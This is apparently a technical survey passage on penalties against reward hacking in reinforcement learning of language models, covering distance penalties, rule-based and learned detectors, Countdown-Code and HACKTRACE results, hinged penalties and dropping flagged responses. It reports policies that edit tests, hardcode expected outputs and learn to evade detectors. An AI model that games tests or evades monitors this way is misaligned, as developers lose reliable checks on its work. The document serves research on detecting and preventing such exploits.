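Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the reference policy's responses. The Mahalanobis distance D gives more weight to shifts in directions where these responses vary little.

The method assumes that hacked responses are outliers in this space and that good ones are not. To check this, the researchers trained policies from four language models, tested them on 15 datasets and had GPT-4 label which responses were hacked. The hacked responses had much larger distances than the normal ones. But GPT-4 looked for common patterns of hacking, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar hacks. The separation also did not appear in an ordinary reward model, so developers can't simply add this penalty to an existing one.

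The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a Llama 2 policy trained with the distance penalty and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties. All the policies used the same type of reward model.

| Test prompts | Against no penalty | Against a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2% to 24.2% | 57.0% to 13.0% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2% to 16.3% | 30.0% to 24.2% |
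| AlpacaFarm | 28.6% to 27.6% | 40.6% to 18.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3% to 18.1% | 31.5% to 27.3% |

The distance penalty helped most on the two sets of safety prompts and made little difference on the general ones. The KL penalty did worst on the general prompts, which fits the paper's argument that it restricts useful changes too much.

The distance penalty could still favour generic answers. If the vectors have K dimensions and follow a normal distribution, the reference policy's own responses typically lie about √K from the average, or 10 when K is 100. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty by writing responses closer to the average than the reference policy's usual output.

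The penalty also limits how far the policy moves more than it controls the direction. If the score were a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with weights w, moving along Σw would raise it with the smallest penalty. The KL penalty produces the same direction in the Gaussian model, with the same side effects on correlated features.

The PPO runs did optimise against D, and GPT-4's preferences, which do not depend on D, suggest that D remained useful under that much optimisation. The paper's measure of hacking is weaker evidence because it counts the responses whose distance is too large to be plausible for the reference policy. A policy trained to keep D small will do well on this measure even if it has found a hack close to the average. A harder test would use best-of-n to select responses with a high penalised score, then have people check those at ordinary distances for hacks.

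## Penalties triggered by rules and learned detectors

Length, disagreement between reward models and distance from the reference policy are general warning signs, but a developer who already knows of a particular exploit can penalise it directly. The detector might be a rule that searches for a stock phrase, a program that checks whether the policy altered the tests for its own code, or a classifier trained on labelled examples. Much of the evidence on such penalties comes from coding tasks and puzzles, where the policy earns its reward by passing tests instead of satisfying a reward model, and where exploits are easier to count than in chat.

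A rule catches only the exploit it describes. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B at programming problems. When the model could edit the tests, 98% of its exploits on held-out problems involved editing them. A rule that flags any change to the tests ranked exploits above honest responses to the same problem 92% of the time, counting ties as half. When the tests were read-only, the exploits were programs that recognised the visible test inputs and printed the expected answers. The rule never flags these, so it did no better than chance.

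Learned detectors can have the same trouble with exploits that are missing from their training data. One classifier trained only on attempts with editable tests ranked the read-only exploits correctly 67% of the time, compared with 99.7% after training on both kinds. (The two settings used different prompts, so these figures don't show that locking the tests pushed the model towards the other exploit.)

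### When an exploit still pays

Suppose that passing the tests earns 3 points, a flagged response earns 0, and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. The 3 points and the 35% come from a coding experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). With these numbers, an honest attempt earns 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points on average. If an exploit always passes the tests and the detector misses a share m of exploits, an exploit earns 3m points on average. An exploit therefore earns more on average than an honest attempt when the detector misses more than 35% of exploits.

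False alarms lower this threshold. If the detector also flags 10% of honest solutions, an honest attempt is worth only 0.945 points, and exploiting earns more reward once the detector misses over 31.5% of exploits. Wong and colleagues make a similar calculation for a detector that is right 90% of the time. Including other parts of the reward, they get 0.8 points for an exploit and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

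In the simple version, the break-even miss rate equals the success rate of honest attempts. Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, this threshold differs for each problem. A detector that misses 20% of exploits makes exploiting worthwhile on every problem that the policy honestly solves less than 20% of the time, even if its average success rate across problems is 35%.

Easier problems seem to reduce exploitation even without a detector. Wong and colleagues found that every unmonitored run on their hard problems ended up exploiting the tests, compared with 60% of runs on their easy ones. An undetected exploit always gets at least as much reward as an honest attempt, but its reward exceeds the average by less when most honest attempts also pass.

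A heavier penalty raises the miss rate above which exploiting yields more reward than not exploiting. If a flag subtracts λ points and the detector's miss rate is m, an exploit is worth 3 − λ(1 − m) on average. The case above has λ at 3. With λ at 6, the threshold is 67.5%. With λ below 1.95, exploiting yields more reward even if the detector catches every exploit.

By the same arithmetic, penalties are more likely to work for rules about phrasing. Suppose a stock opening adds 0.2 points to a reward model's score and each flag subtracts 0.5 points, the amount Baldo and colleagues use. The opening raises the expected reward only if the detector misses it more than 60% of the time. A policy that drops the opening loses 0.2 points and needs no new skill, whereas a policy that gives up a coding exploit has to solve the problem instead.

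These thresholds are based on a fixed miss rate, but training can raise the miss rate because only missed exploits earn a reward. This happened with the earlier flag, whose catch rate fell from 90% to 6%. A low average miss rate therefore doesn't guarantee that training will discourage exploits. Suppose the detector misses 5% of one kind of exploit and 80% of another, and the first kind makes up 90% of the exploits at the start. The overall miss rate is 12.5%, and the average exploit earns 0.375 points, far less than an honest attempt. But the second kind earns 2.4 points on average, so training makes it more common.

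A detector with random errors would not have this weakness, since it would miss every kind of exploit equally often. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, most runs still exploited the reward when the penalties came from realistic detectors, while simulated detectors with random errors did as well or better at similar or lower accuracy. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore less informative than whether its misses share a property the policy can learn.

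### A penalty based on the true outcome

The clearest success for a penalty comes from a setting where the detector catches every exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The policy returns its solution in one file and the test in another, so it can pass by changing the problem or the test. Software can check every answer against the original problem, which gives the true reward for each response.

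Researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were cheats. Training with GRPO then raised the model's cheating rate from almost zero to over 96%. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat.

The penalty subtracts p from the reward for a pass that doesn't solve the original puzzle:

- a correct solution earns 1
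- an exploit earns 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75
- a failure earns 0.

All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones reduced it more. True reward improved throughout training. The reduction in cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% as the penalty increased. On a set of LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%.

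This result is better than the incentives alone would suggest, because an exploit always earned more than an honest failure. With p at 0.25, an exploit earned 0.75, so honest attempts earned a higher average reward only on puzzles the policy could solve more than 75% of the time. On the hardest puzzles, the size of the penalty may not matter, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group exploits the test and the other seven fail, the exploit gets the same boost whether it earned 0.75 or 0.25. The penalty can discourage cheating only in groups that also contain an honest success, so any remaining exploits should cluster on puzzles the policy can't solve.

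Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalties with several other remedies on the same model. A mild instruction not to modify the test also reduced cheating, but true reward levelled off near 40%. With a sterner instruction, true reward fell to zero. The sterner instruction would have looked like a success if they had reported only the cheating rate, because a policy can have a very low cheating rate while solving nothing.

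They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the policy to use the exploit during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The policy used the exploit in almost every response while the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. True reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing the cheating examples, fewer than 200 in all, from the fine-tuning data and then running the same reinforcement learning without a penalty. Cheating stayed near zero, and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Filtering the data lowers the exploit's probability under the reference policy, perhaps so far that training never samples it.

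Filtering can't help when the policy finds an exploit without having seen examples of it. Two of the eight models in the study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without any fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions.

The study provides little evidence about imperfect detectors because its penalty used the true outcome. A developer who has that signal could train on it directly, which is equivalent to setting p to 1. Khalifa and colleagues reply that comparing the files before and after would give the same flag more easily, because every exploit in this task requires changing a file. However, a file comparison would also penalise a correct solution that came with an altered test, which their penalty does not. Their larger point still holds for exploits that leave a definite trace, such as a changed file, but flattery or an invented detail in a chat reply leaves no such trace.

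### Learned detectors over a long training run

Jiang and colleagues tested penalties from imperfect detectors by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems with read-only tests. Passing the visible tests earned 1 point, and the penalty was λ times a detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each passing solution was honest.

The prompt told the policy to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and said that recognising the example inputs counted as success. The untrained model exploited the tests in 22% of attempts with these permissions and 0.9% without them. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can overcome an explicit invitation to cheat. Exploits might develop differently in a run where they start out rare.

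The penalty had to be heavy to work. The table shows results from the first 120 training steps with a detector that uses the policy's internal states, which are the numbers the network computes while generating text. Some training problems had tests that required a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass them.

| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
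|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a weight of 0.5, an exploit still earns at least half a point even when the detector is certain, while an honest failure earns nothing, so the break-even calculation predicts that the penalty will fail. That calculation can't fully explain the result, though, because another detector at the same weight reduced cheating to 53%. Jiang and colleagues could not say why the two detectors differed.

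The heavier penalties also raised true reward. At weights of 2 and 10, about 16% of attempts passed honestly and also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty. "Honest" here means only that the program tried to solve the problem, and many honest solutions still failed the hidden tests.

Jiang and colleagues then continued training to see which detectors stayed accurate. The next table compares four of them at a weight of 10. The AUROC here is the chance that a detector ranks an exploit above an honest solution. The first column gives the AUROC on a fixed test set, and the last gives it on the policy's own passing solutions during steps 121 to 240. The middle columns come from held-out problems at steps 140 to 240.

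| Basis of the detector's score | AUROC before training | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly | AUROC on the policy's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.967 | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| 22 measured properties of the files | 0.973 | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| Internal states while writing | 0.997 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |
| Internal states when asked about honesty | 0.998 | 1.1% | 29.3% | 0.91 |

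With the word-count detector, 46% of the policy's passing responses to training problems in steps 121 to 240 cheated, compared with 1.5% with a detector that used internal states. The word-count detector's AUROC of 0.14 means that it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than exploits, so the penalty had started to favour cheating.

Most of the exploits came from a few of the eight runs, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% in the table is 0.5% to 47.6%. The large contrast shows that this detector can fail under training, but not how often it will.

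The second detector in the table held up just as well without using internal states. It measured only properties of the finished files, such as how many of the expected answers appeared in the program. Before training, its AUROC was almost the same as that of the word-count detector, so a developer choosing between them on a fixed test set would have had little reason to prefer the one that held up. One plausible reason it did better is that a program can't print a memorised answer without containing that answer in some form, so part of what this detector measures is necessary for the exploit to work.

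A detector's performance also depends on which exploits are labelled in its training data. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors on labels for every attempted exploit and others on labels for only the successful ones, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on attempts recognised attempts with AUROCs of 0.95 or more. Detectors trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and most of them ranked attempted exploits below honest responses. These detectors can learn to treat failing the visible tests as a sign of honesty, because most honest responses failed them, but many attempted exploits failed them too.

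### Raw scores and hinged penalties

A detector can rank responses well and still work poorly as a penalty if its scores for honest responses are too high. This happened with an early version of the fourth detector in the table. Jiang and colleagues score a response by showing the policy its finished files, asking whether it responded truthfully, supplying the answer "Yes", and feeding the resulting internal states to a classifier. They trained the early version on incomplete labels, which counted many failed exploits as honest.

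Late in the first 120 steps, this detector gave fewer than 3% of the honest passing solutions a score of 0.5 or more, so as a yes-or-no classifier it rarely raised a false alarm. But the average score of those solutions was about 0.2, which a penalty weight of 10 turned into a deduction of 2 points, while a pass earned only 1. Honest passing solutions therefore lost a point on average, and the policy could get a higher reward by submitting nothing. The share of attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell to 2%. The detector's AUROC on the policy's passing solutions stayed above 0.9 throughout, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

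A hinged penalty charges nothing below a threshold. The version that Jiang and colleagues tested subtracts λ × max(0, score − 0.5). The following invented scores show what changes at a weight of 10:

| Response | Score | Reward with raw penalty | Reward with hinged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution that passes | 0.20 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Empty file | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Obvious exploit | 0.90 | −8.0 | −3.0 |
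| Borderline exploit | 0.55 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

The empty file earns the most under the raw penalty, but the hinge gives the honest solution the highest reward and still penalizes the obvious exploit heavily. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that any exploit scoring below 0.6 now earns more than an honest failure, whereas under the raw penalty it would have to score below 0.1.

Over steps 260 to 360, 17.1% of attempts passed honestly with the hinge, compared with 6.2% with the raw score. The share of passing solutions that cheated was 5.2% with the hinge and 0.6% with the raw score. Only six runs with the hinge and eight with the raw score lasted that long, and the 95% intervals for cheating overlap, so the evidence that the hinge increased cheating is weaker than the evidence that it increased honest solutions.

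Retraining the detector on more complete labels worked better than the hinge. With the raw score and the same weight, the retrained detector kept honest passes at 26.2% over the same steps, with 0.5% of passing solutions cheating. This suggests that the hinge mainly compensates for inflated scores on honest work. It is still an easy precaution, since a developer can't know before training how high those scores will get. During the run, the developer can monitor them by comparing the average penalty on honest passing solutions with the reward for a pass.

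### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

A developer can drop a flagged response from the update instead of penalising it. Dropping happens during reinforcement learning, after the policy has produced the exploit, whereas the filtering in the puzzle experiment removed examples from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began.

The two methods treat a caught exploit very differently. A penalty lowers its probability, while dropping gives the policy no direct feedback about it. Return to the example in which a pass earns 3 points, a flagged response earns 0 and an honest attempt is worth 1.05. Suppose exploits are still rare, so that the average reward in a group is also about 1.05, and ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The average push towards exploiting is then

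- with the penalty: 3m − 1.05
- with dropping: m × (3 − 1.05) = 1.95m.

The penalty pushes the policy away from exploiting until the miss rate m reaches 35%, while dropping the detected exploits pushes it towards exploiting at any miss rate above zero. If the detector misses 10% of exploits, the penalty's push has a strength of 0.75 and the push from dropping has a strength of about 0.2. Dropping can slow the growth of an exploit, but the few exploits that the detector misses still earn a high reward, and nothing offsets it.

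Dropping has two advantages. A false alarm does less harm, because the policy loses one useful example instead of learning to avoid an honest solution. The policy also gains less from making its exploits harder to detect. Switching from an exploit that the detector always catches to one that it always misses improves the push by 3 points with the penalty but by only 1.95 with dropping. With a penalty weight of 6, the same switch improves the push by 6 points. The heavier the penalty, the more strongly training favours exploits that the detector misses over those it catches.

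Wong and colleagues found that stronger signals from a detector suppressed exploits more effectively, but policies also learned to evade the detector more often. They recommend dropping flagged responses when the detector uses the policy's internal states, although some runs that did this still ended up exploiting the tests. When another language model judged the responses, dropping flagged ones had no advantage over penalizing them.
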